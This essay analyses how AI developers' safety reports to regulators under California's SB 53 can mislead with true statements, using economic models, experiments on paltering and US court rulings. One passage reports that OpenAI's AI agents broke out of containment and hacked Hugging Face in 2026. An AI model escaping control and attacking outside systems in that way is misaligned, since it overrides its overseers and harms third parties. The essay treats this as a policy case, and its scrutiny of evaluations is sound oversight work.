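# What honest disclosure by AI developers to regulators should require beyond literal truth

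## What AI developers report and how a true statement can mislead

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and report the results to governments and the public. California made much of this reporting mandatory with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in 2026, according to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois now have laws built on the same elements. These laws work only if the reports are honest, and a report can be dishonest even if every sentence in it is true.

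Suppose a developer truthfully tells a regulator that its new model "passed" a test of biological-weapons skills, meaning that the model could not do the dangerous things the test asked of it. The developer does not mention that the model failed seven earlier versions of the test. If a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of passing any single version by luck, independently of the others, its chance of passing at least one of eight is about 83%. A developer who keeps trying new versions will therefore usually get a pass. The regulator, who has heard about only one test, takes the result as decent evidence of safety, but would probably conclude that the model was unsafe if it knew about all eight.

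Anyone who wants to prevent true but misleading reports has to work out how to draft a disclosure duty that catches them without punishing honest mistakes. They also need a way to detect a breach, since checking the report sentence by sentence will turn up nothing false.

### The basic terms

The developer in the example told a half-truth, which is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out something the reader needs in order to understand it. Telling the regulator nothing at all about biological-weapons testing would have been a pure omission, which is silence that doesn't make anything the speaker has said misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a securities case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the fraud rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. JD Supra's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* reproduces the Court's illustration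 of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Keeping quiet about it is a pure omission, while telling his parents that he had dessert is a half-truth.

Keeping quiet breaks the law only where there is a duty to disclose, a legal obligation to volunteer information even if no one asks for it. Since no report can contain everything, these rules usually concern material facts, those important enough that omitting or misstating them counts in law. The seven failed tests would surely be material, but the name of the engineer who ran them would not. Many facts in between are open to argument, and the legal test for materiality varies with the law and with the reader to whom the facts must matter.

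### Who files what under SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The act, reproduced by AGORA in *California SB 53* (2025), sets up four kinds of document.

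| Document | What it holds | Who files it | Where it goes | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's own rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | The developer's website | Yearly review; within 30 days of a material change, the new version and a justification |
| System card, serving as the act's "transparency report" | Basic facts about the model; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | All frontier developers | The developer's website | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
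| Summary of risks from internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Incident report | A short, plain account of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, exempt from public-records requests | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if lives are in imminent danger |

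Developers may black out parts of the published documents to protect things like trade secrets and public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

The law leaves the content of these disclosures fairly open. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis *SB 53* (2025) that the bill prescribes no particular standards for them and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Of the four disclosures, the quarterly summaries are the least clearly defined. Developers use models internally, for example to write code or generate training data, sometimes well before release. Anthropic staff, for instance, used the Mythos model widely while it was still in development. Outsiders see little of this use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno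 and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that SB 53 requires summaries of the risk assessments but doesn't specify what information about internal use they should include. Two honest developers could therefore file very different summaries, and a less honest one would have plenty of room to mislead.

The regulator depends on the developer for information because the developer has the model, the test logs, the abandoned test runs and the staff who know which results worried them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain that accepts this dependence. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The phrase "trust but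 verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that preceded the act.

For now, regulators mostly rely on what developers choose to tell them rather than verifying it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to check compliance and leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The bill's history supports that objection. The Assembly committee recorded that amendments had dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and had moved risk assessments for internal models out of public view and into the confidential summaries. California began to fill this gap in September 2026, when it enacted a scheme for certifying independent organisations to review AI models. In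 November, the Governor recommended mandatory independent testing and wider incident reporting in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but these recommendations are not yet law.

### Eight ways to mislead with true statements

Each row below pairs a hypothetical statement that is literally true with the fact that would change how a regulator reads it. In the third row, "elicitation" means testers' efforts to draw out a model's full ability, for example with tools, better prompts or extra training.

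| Way of misleading | True statement | What the reader does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Selected results | "Our safeguards blocked the role-play attack." | Two other attacks got through. |
| Missing denominators | "Testers found no harmful answers." | They tried 20 prompts, once each. |
| Weak elicitation | "The model could not complete the hacking tasks." | It had no tools and one attempt at each. |
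| A different model | "The model refused every request for weapons advice." | Customers get a later version that refuses less. |
| Narrow definitions | "We had no loss-of-control incidents this quarter." | The company counts only incidents that injure someone. |
| Vague hedges | "The model may give novices some limited help." | In a trial, it doubled novices' success rate. |
| Burial in detail | "Full results appear in the appendix." | The one alarming result is on page 212. |
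| Stale statements | "No outside tester has broken our safeguards." | That was true in March. Someone broke them in May. |

Real reports contain gaps of most of these kinds, although an outsider can rarely tell whether anyone intended them. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that developers can report selectively, emphasising the defences they evaluated while omitting attacks that nobody ran or results that are awkward to disclose. The choice of comparison can also mislead. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemistry and biology tests with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them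 on the other three.

Missing denominators are the easiest to put numbers on. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model: that it gives harmful answers at some worrying rate p, or at a lower, acceptable rate, for instance half of p. If testers run n independent prompts and see no harmful answer, the odds in favour of the worrying hypothesis get multiplied by

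((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and a worrying rate of one in 100, the factor is about 0.07, which is strong evidence of safety. A factor of 1 would mean no evidence at all. With the same 520 prompts and a worrying rate of one in 1,000, the factor is 0.77. With 50 prompts, it is 0.78 even for a rate of one in 100. The statement "We found no harmful answers" is true in all three cases. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This is a problem for SB 53, which deals entirely with rare, catastrophic harms.

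The number of tries per prompt also matters. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a shallow test that, like standard benchmarks, tries each prompt once or a few times. Roughly two-thirds of the prompts produced no failure, even for the model that failed more often.

Weak elicitation is harder for an outsider to establish, because the evidence for it is usually missing from the report as well. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of drawing out less than their models could do, and of sharing too little for outsiders to tell how much less. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gave the example of Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks of two to eight hours, when the model seemed substantially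 under-elicited on at least one of the tests. This is one critic's judgement, but it fits Reed and colleagues' finding that none of the three reports they examined gave full details of how the testers had elicited the model's abilities.

The model tested may also differ from the one people use. Testing a model with its safeguards on shows a regulator what an ordinary user would get, but little about what someone could extract after removing them. Testing a version that rarely refuses reveals the underlying ability and leaves open whether the safeguards hold. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* found that some reports on models that are now old covered only one of the two. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. Anthropic's on Claude 3 and 3.5 covered only "low-refusal" versions and did not clearly define the term. OpenAI had reported results for both versions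 of o1.

Sometimes the narrow definition comes from the law. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A company in that position could truthfully write that it had no critical safety incidents.

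Regulators cannot check vague hedges. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* objected that OpenAI had not explained how it reached this view or what result would change it. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues studied gave concrete conditions under which its conclusions about the model's abilities would turn out false. A vague document can also satisfy a disclosure law. Under AB 2013, California's law on training data, OpenAI posted a short document that mentions "a variety of data sources, including publicly available data", while Anthropic tried to cover every item the law lists. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) uses this contrast to argue that requiring a disclosure does not guarantee the transparency lawmakers wanted.

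The best evidence on stale statements concerns safety frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of these frameworks with the developers' accounts of what had changed. Across twelve pairs of versions, the accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes clearly. The figure drops to 30% if an account gets credit for naming the commitment, or its general type, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. A language model did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, a regulator using an earlier version of a framework may be relying on a commitment that the developer has since dropped.

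Zhu's data also contain the nearest thing to evidence on burial. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons that show every change in wording, which is about as complete as disclosure can get, but they do not mark which changes matter. In the comparison that Zhu traced in full, the document had 61 commitments and five material changes, which readers had to find for themselves.

### Lies, half-truths and honest errors

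The statement "the model passed" could be a lie, a half-truth or an honest error. It is a lie if the model failed and the writer knows it. It is a half-truth if the model passed on the eighth attempt and the writer leaves out the first seven. It is an honest error if the logging software recorded a failure as a pass and the staff had good reason to rely on it. These categories can overlap because people also leave things out by accident, and a statement can mislead whatever its author knew or intended.

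Lawmakers treat lies and half-truths differently partly because they require different proof. An investigator can expose a lie by comparing the statement with the facts, but this doesn't work for a half-truth, which matches the facts. Every statement leaves something out, so a court has to ask whether the missing fact was material and whether the statement misleads without it. The securities rule in *Macquarie* therefore separately prohibits untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep a statement from misleading.

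The difference with honest error is blame. Someone suing under that securities rule must also prove scienter, a culpable state of mind, which Bond Case Briefs' *Lies and Half Truths and Omissions, Oh My* (2024) lists among the six elements of a claim. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Leniency toward mistakes also has a practical basis, because AI testing is a young field in which careful people get things wrong, and a developer who expects a penalty for every error has good reason to write less and hedge more.

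Whether a true statement is a half-truth can depend on what the developer knew, as OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model shows. The report gave o3 a score of 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same as the earlier model o1, which suggested no progress in a dangerous field. As Reed and colleagues recount, OpenAI had used an easy format, in which the model picks a single correct answer, and the report disclosed this. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer. There o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the original report had left readers with the wrong idea. But SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out, and nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI knew the easy format might be hiding a difference. If OpenAI had run both formats and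 reported only the easy one, the same paragraph would have been a half-truth.

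## How readers respond to half-truths and to silence

A ban on lies is easier to enforce than a ban on half-truths. It might be enough if regulators assumed that whatever a developer left out was bad news, because the developer would then gain nothing by leaving it out. Economists have a well-known argument that sensible readers will assume this, and laboratory experiments have tested whether people do.

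### Why silence should give bad news away

Suppose a developer has run a test that scores its model's safety from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), and that each score is equally likely. The developer can publish the score or keep quiet, but it can't publish a false score, because the regulator would check. It wants the regulator to rate the model's safety as highly as possible.

If every developer stayed silent regardless of its score, the regulator would have to assume the average, which is 3. A developer with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by publishing. Once those developers publish, the regulator can infer that a silent developer has at most a 3, so it lowers its estimate of a silent developer's score to 2, and a developer with a 3 wants to publish as well. This continues until only developers with the worst score stay silent.

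| Scores still silent | Regulator's estimate for a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

This is the unravelling argument, and its classic statements are Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). If it held for AI developers, a ban on lies would make the published scores trustworthy and the regulator's scepticism would take care of the rest. But it needs several assumptions:

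- The developer can prove its score and can't get away with a false one.
- The regulator knows that the developer has a score.
- Publishing costs the developer little.
- The regulator's response changes with every change in its estimate.
- The regulator knows what the developer wants, notices that the score is missing and draws the right conclusion.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed slightly. For instance, publishing a safety result might expose trade secrets, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure is still possible unless the harm from disclosing is so great that some senders would rather be taken for the worst type. In the example, a developer with a result of 2 gains one point by publishing, so it stays silent only if publishing would harm it by more than that.

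The assumption about responses is less likely to hold, because regulators often face a yes-or-no choice. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that such a choice can let the sender withhold information. Suppose the regulator opens an investigation only when it expects a score below 2. Developers with scores of 1, 2 and 3 can then all stay silent. Their average is 2, so the regulator doesn't investigate, and the developer with a 3 gains nothing by disclosing its score.

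### When silence has an innocent explanation

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the regulator knows what results the developer has. Dye (1985) began a line of work that drops this assumption, according to *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023). *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) sums up the common finding that unravelling fails when the reader is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none.

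To see why, take ten developers. Five have run the test and got one each of the scores from 1 to 5. The other five never ran it, and their models would average 3 if they did. The developers with a 3, a 4 and a 5 publish. The remaining seven say nothing, and the regulator can't tell which of them have something to hide. The best estimate for a silent developer is therefore

(5 × 3 + 1 + 2) / 7 ≈ 2.6

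The developers that scored 1 and 2 are happy to be taken for a 2.6, and the one that scored 3 still prefers to publish, so no developer has a reason to change what it does. The regulator has made no mistake in reading the silence as sceptically as the evidence allows, but it still overrates the two most dangerous models and underrates the five untested ones. It could assume the worst of every silent developer, but then it would treat five developers with nothing to hide as if they had the worst score.

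A frontier developer arguably has no excuse for not running an important safety test, which is a good reason to require the test. With that requirement, the argument would hold again for tests on a known list. But the requirement doesn't help with results that nobody outside the company knows to ask about, such as the seven versions that failed before one passed. Doctors similarly can't tell how many unpublished drug trials lie behind a published one.

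Suspicion also burdens honest developers. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a model by Henry (2009) in which a sender chooses how much costly research to do. If readers can't see how much research the sender did, the sender may do extra research just to offset their suspicion that it is showing them only selected results.

Half-truths are harder for a regulator to handle than silence. A regulator can see that a score is missing, but a reassuring sentence like "the model passed" hides the omission. To apply the unravelling argument to that sentence, the regulator would have to think of every fact the developer could have added and assume the worst about each. No report can mention everything, so a regulator that did this consistently would conclude that every model was dangerous.

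### What people do with hidden and obscured numbers

The experiments test the last assumption on the list, that readers draw the right conclusion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then estimated it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld varied with how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence, but when they learned the truth after every round, behaviour moved towards what the unravelling argument predicts.

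That result is fairly encouraging for a ban on lies, at least where readers learn how often silence has misled them. The same economists' other experiment is less encouraging, and it is closer to the situation under a mandatory reporting law because senders had to tell the truth and could choose only how clearly to tell it. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) describes a 30-round game played by 294 people aged 25 or under. In each round, the computer gave a sender a secret whole number from 1 to 10. The sender chose a report length from 1 to 20, and the computer produced that many integers adding up to the secret number. A sender with a 3 could show the receiver either "3" or a table of 20 positive and negative integers that summed to 3. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, senders earned more for high ones, and both knew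 this.

Senders used reports of five integers or fewer less than half the time, although everyone with a number above 1 would have sent a simple report if unravelling had worked. When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72% of reports contained at least 15 integers, and when it was 9 or 10, more than 72% contained five or fewer.

Senders benefited from obscuring bad numbers. Receivers guessed 1.2 too high on average when the number was 1 and 0.9 too high when it was 2, but about 0.4 too low for 9 and 10. Some of this error arose because nobody could guess below 1, and some because the computer guessed at random for receivers who ran out of time. But receivers also guessed too high when senders used long reports to obscure middling numbers. The median guess was correct for every secret number, which suggests that a minority of badly wrong guesses caused the average errors. Senders with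 a 2 still earned about 71% more than they would have if unravelling had worked.

The participants seem to have known that long reports usually meant bad news but failed to apply this to the report in front of them. After the game, the researchers asked them what the average secret number had been behind reports of 16 to 20 integers. Their answers averaged 2.5, which was more pessimistic than the true average of 3.6. Yet their guesses during the game, for reports of the same length, averaged 4.2.

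Jin and colleagues attribute part of the failure to overconfidence. A receiver who adds up a long report and gets 7 ought to suspect an arithmetic slip, because senders with a 7 rarely write long reports. An overconfident receiver will guess 7 anyway. About 34% of those who took a maths test after the game overestimated how well they had done, while only about 13% of all participants naively overestimated the numbers behind the longest reports.

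Feedback helped less here than it had with silence. Participants learned the secret number after every round, and receivers got better at reading complicated reports. Their losses, measured against the best available guess, fell from about 18% to about 13%. But senders with the lowest number also learned to obscure it more as the game went on, and receivers were still guessing too high in the last ten rounds.

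A regulator can't solve this by distrusting every long report. Aghamolla and Smith (2022) observe in *Strategic complexity in disclosure* that company managers sometimes use complexity to obscure and sometimes to inform. Thorough and evasive accounts of a biological-weapons evaluation will both be long and technical.

### Deceiving with true statements

In the number games, senders could only hide or obscure a fact. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studied paltering, which is deliberately using true statements to create a false impression. Such half-truths are closer to what a misleading safety report would contain.

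In one of their experiments, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The seller, who knew that the buyer's firm built housing, asked whether the buyer planned to use the land commercially. Every buyer did. Some admitted it, some lied, and the rest paltered with replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Sellers then wrote down the lowest price they would accept. Later, they learned the truth and rated the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

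| Buyer's answer | Lowest price the seller would accept | Sellers who realised the plan was commercial | Honesty rating after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

The differences between paltering and lying were small enough to be due to chance. Before the truth came out, sellers trusted palterers about as much as they trusted honest buyers.

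People who palter judge themselves less harshly than the people they mislead do. Rogers and colleagues ran another version of the land sale in an online chat between 98 pairs of participants, and told each buyer either to palter or to answer accurately, directly and without lying. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they had misled gave them 2.8. These buyers made 16% more profit than the others when they reached a deal, but 15% of their negotiations failed, compared with 2% for the others. Counting the failed negotiations, the two groups earned about the same.

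People are more willing to palter than to lie because they judge paltering less harshly. In an experiment about selling a used car that had twice failed to start, 71% of participants choosing between paltering and telling the truth chose to palter. Of those choosing between lying and telling the truth, 55% chose to lie, even though lying offered a better chance of a sale (80%, against 60% for paltering). In a survey of 184 experienced negotiators, all executives on a Harvard course, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21% said they lied.

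The figures for the executives deserve extra caution because Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, later faced accusations of fabricating data in other work, which she denies. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked him to reconsider one of the dismissals (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

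The blog Data Colada reported evidence of tampering in four of Gino's papers, all since retracted, and *Artful Paltering* isn't one of them. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on the paper say she took part in data collection only for the survey of executives, and the fourth answered "don't know" for every study. Many Co-Authors posts such answers without vetting them, but if the three are right, the experiments don't depend on data she collected. Rogers has posted the survey data for anyone to check.

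### From students to regulators

The participants were mostly students and online workers playing for small sums, often under time limits, and none were regulators. A safety agency has specialists, more time and the option of asking follow-up questions, so the size of the errors in the laboratory is weak evidence of how large an agency's errors would be.

Expertise might help less than one would hope, though. Reading an evaluation report is much harder than adding up 20 integers, and Jin and colleagues cite research finding that overconfidence grows with task difficulty. An expert who works through a technical appendix and finds nothing alarming could easily make the same mistake as the receiver who added up the integers and got 7.

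The number games kept players anonymous and shuffled the pairs, whereas a large frontier developer files with the same state office every few months and would lose that office's trust if it discovered a half-truth. But the students in the land sale lost trust in the palterers only because the researchers told them the truth, and a regulator may never find out. Catastrophic harms are rare and the test logs stay with the company, so a regulator could read reports for years without clearly learning which of them were misleading. The regulator is therefore more like the receivers who got no feedback.

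The problem in the ten-developer example applies fully here, because it doesn't depend on anyone being naive. Even a perfectly rational regulator with unlimited time could not tell a developer that never ran a test from one that ran it and withheld the result.

### What a drafter can take from this

The rules should therefore explicitly ban misleading true statements as well as lies. A general call for honesty would leave developers too much room to decide what honesty means. In the online land sale, 20% of the buyers told to answer accurately, directly and without lying still used true statements to mislead.

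Direct questions encourage disclosure. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Schweitzer and Croson (1999) about the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never revealed the fault to buyers who didn't ask directly about problems. They were far more likely to reveal it when asked, although some lied. But the sellers in the land sale also asked a direct question, and many accepted a reply about the buyer's past projects as an answer. A reporting form should therefore require a yes or no before any explanation. A developer that wants to hide seven failures would then have to lie outright, which people seem more reluctant to do and investigators can more easily prove.

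The form should also require developers to say when they have no result. If each of the ten developers had to state whether it had run the test, and faced a penalty for a false answer, the five that hadn't run it would say so. The two with bad scores could no longer hide among them, and the unravelling argument would start to apply again. But a worrying result from a test that no regulator thought to list would stay hidden unless the law also required the developer to disclose it unprompted.

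## Choosing between false, misleading and incomplete in the law's wording

A court may refuse to read a ban on misleading statements into a law that mentions only false ones. The U.S. Supreme Court has done so twice, in 1973 and in 2025, in cases where people gave a questioner true but partial information. Both decisions depended on the wording of the statute, so anyone drafting a disclosure duty for AI developers should know how courts have interpreted the usual phrases.

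### When the law bans only false statements

Samuel Bronston's company made films in Europe and once had 37 bank accounts in five countries. After it ran into financial trouble, a creditor's lawyer questioned him under oath about its assets. The lawyer asked whether Bronston had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for almost five years. A jury convicted him of perjury.

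The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). The perjury statute applies to a witness who states something he "does not believe to be true". Chief Justice Burger wrote that it doesn't cover a true statement that implies something false, even if the witness meant to mislead. He thought the questioning lawyer should have noticed that Bronston hadn't answered the question, and should have asked it again.

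That remedy works only if the questioner can see the evasion. Burger contrasted Bronston's answer with that of a person who enters a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. Nothing in "five" would alert the questioner, and Burger doubted that the answer was even technically true. A report that the model "passed" its biological-weapons test, when it had failed seven earlier versions, would also give the reader no reason to ask more. Even visible evasions often succeed, as they did for the palterers in the land-sale experiment.

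Burger also explained in a footnote why fraud law is stricter than perjury law about the selective use of true statements. Lawyers and the judge largely control what a witness discloses, whereas a fraudster usually chooses and arranges the facts. A developer does the same in a safety report by deciding which tests to describe, in what order and in how much detail, so *Bronston* is a poor model for a reporting law.

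In the more recent case, Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, borrowed $110,000 from a bank in 2011 and another $109,000 in two later loans. The bank failed, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the regulator that insures bank deposits, took over collecting its loans. In 2018 Thompson received a bill for about $269,000, including interest. He phoned to dispute it, saying he thought he had borrowed $110,000. Prosecutors charged him under 18 U.S.C. § 1014, which prohibits knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. A jury convicted him, and he argued afterwards that he had told the truth, because he did borrow $110,000 before he borrowed the rest.

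The trial judge and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, thought this made no difference because they read the statute as covering misleading statements too. The Sixth Circuit had decided in 2013 that the statute did not cover them. For several years, then, whether a half-truth of this kind was a federal crime depended on where in the country the case arose.

In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously adopted the narrower reading. The Court reasoned that a misleading statement can be true, and a true statement isn't false. It also gave weight to the absence of the phrase "false or misleading" from this law, because Congress had used it in many others. The opinion gives the example of a surgeon who misleads a patient by truthfully saying that he has performed an operation a hundred times, without adding that 99 of the people he operated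 on died.

Under the Court's reading, adding "any" doesn't extend a ban on false statements to misleading ones, because "any false statement" must still be false. "False and misleading" is also risky, because a court may require both. When the government cited a 1938 decision that had used this phrase to describe an earlier version of the statute, the Court answered that "and" is not "or". The Court also recalled that in 1997 it had refused to add a materiality requirement to § 1014 because the text doesn't mention one, and that in 1982 it had overturned a conviction for depositing bad cheques because a cheque asserts no fact and so can't be true or false. A developer could make the same argument about a green square on a risk chart or a file of raw test logs, unless the law defines "statement" to include them.

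### How far context can stretch "false"

A ban on false statements can still cover some half-truths, because the meaning of an answer depends on the question. Thompson conceded that his statement would have been false if someone had asked him whether he had borrowed $269,000. In a separate opinion, Justice Alito imagined a mother who finds an empty plate and asks her daughter whether she ate all the cookies. The daughter, who ate twelve, says "I ate three." Alito considered this false in context because it implies that she ate only three. He added that no clear line separates statements that are false in context from those that are merely misleading.

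This is another reason for reporting forms to ask precise questions. If a form asks how many versions of a test a developer ran, a developer that ran eight and answers "one" has made a false statement, even under a law that prohibits only false statements.

The Supreme Court sent Thompson's case back to the Seventh Circuit to decide only whether a reasonable jury could have found that his statements were false. The judgment issued on April 22, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States*. Justice Jackson thought the appeals court had little left to do except uphold the verdict, since the trial judge had told the jurors to convict only if the statements were false. Thompson had also allegedly told FDIC contractors that the $110,000 was for home improvement. The money had gone to a law firm, and he never argued that this remark was true. The Supreme Court's reading of "false"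 stands whichever way the appeals court rules.

Defence lawyers have started to use that reading elsewhere. Quinn Emanuel's *Misleading But Not False* (2025), a law firm's review of the decision, listed several other federal laws the argument might apply to, including those on false statements about passports, citizenship and highway projects. It also listed the False Claims Act, which protects government money, but that example is weaker because the act covers "fraudulent" claims as well as false ones, and the Supreme Court held in 2016 that some half-truths can breach it.

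*Thompson* doesn't excuse every omission either. In an appeal over payments by the Illinois electricity company ComEd, a lawyer for the lobbyist Michael McClain relied on the decision to argue that failing to disclose certain subcontractors was not a crime, according to IPM Newsroom's *7th Circuit orders release, new trial for two ‘ComEd Four’ defendants*. The court ordered a new trial for McClain and a co-defendant but refused to acquit them. It found more than enough evidence for jurors to decide that the two had falsified records, WNIJ (2026) reported.

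### Rules that cover half-truths

American fraud law has long treated half-truths as a kind of misrepresentation. The standard summary is the Restatement (Second) of Torts, compiled from court decisions by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. Under section 529, a statement that is true "so far as it goes" is fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes that leaving out further facts makes it materially misleading. In a typical case, a seller of land tells a buyer about two roads that may be built nearby but not about a third that might cut the property in half.

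The Restatement shows that a ban on half-truths wouldn't burden AI developers unusually, because anyone who sells a house in most of the United States is already subject to something similar. The rule also leaves sellers some freedom, since it requires only the facts needed to correct the impression they have created. However, a Restatement isn't a statute, and a regulator can't fine anyone for breaching it.

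Rule 10b-5(b), the securities rule in *Macquarie*, works similarly. Its ban on omissions covers only the material facts needed to keep "the statements made" from misleading. The facts of *Macquarie* show what this wording can leave out. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for shipping fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%.

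An investor, Moab Partners, sued Macquarie. A separate regulation, Item 303, requires companies to disclose known trends that are likely to affect their income, and Moab argued that Macquarie had broken Rule 10b-5(b) by failing to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this failure was not enough and that Moab also had to identify a statement by Macquarie that the omission made misleading.

Moab and the federal government answered this with an argument like the unravelling argument. They said investors know that companies must disclose such trends, so they will take silence to mean that there are none. The Court rejected the argument because it would make every missing item a half-truth and the words "statements made" redundant. Someone drafting a law on AI reports therefore can't count on a court to accept that a gap in a report misled a regulator, even if everyone involved knew that the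 law required something there.

Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which applies to the registration statements that companies file before selling shares, covers lies, half-truths and the omission of a material fact "required to be stated therein". That wording extends liability to silence, but only where another rule lists what the document must contain. The Court also pointed out that the Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce Item 303 directly, so an omission that gives investors no claim under Rule 10b-5(b) may still break the law.

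Under California's Unfair Competition Law, by contrast, courts ask whether members of the public are likely to be deceived, even if the speaker didn't intend to deceive them. The law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and misleading advertising. In *Day v. AT&T* (1998), a case about prepaid phone cards, the California Court of Appeal said that even a true statement can break the law if it is likely to mislead consumers, for instance because it leaves out relevant information. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim under this law to proceed over Nike's statements in press releases and letters about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. An AI developer's public assurances about its safety practices seem fairly similar to those statements.

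But the test works poorly for confidential reports. If a developer misleads California's Office of Emergency Services in a quarterly summary that consumers will never see, it is hard to argue that the public was likely to be deceived. A reporting law therefore needs a test that refers to the regulator.

### The wording of the AI laws

Since January 1, 2026, SB 53 has barred a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from ..." or about how it manages that risk. The act also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their safety frameworks. Its good-faith exception applies to both bans.

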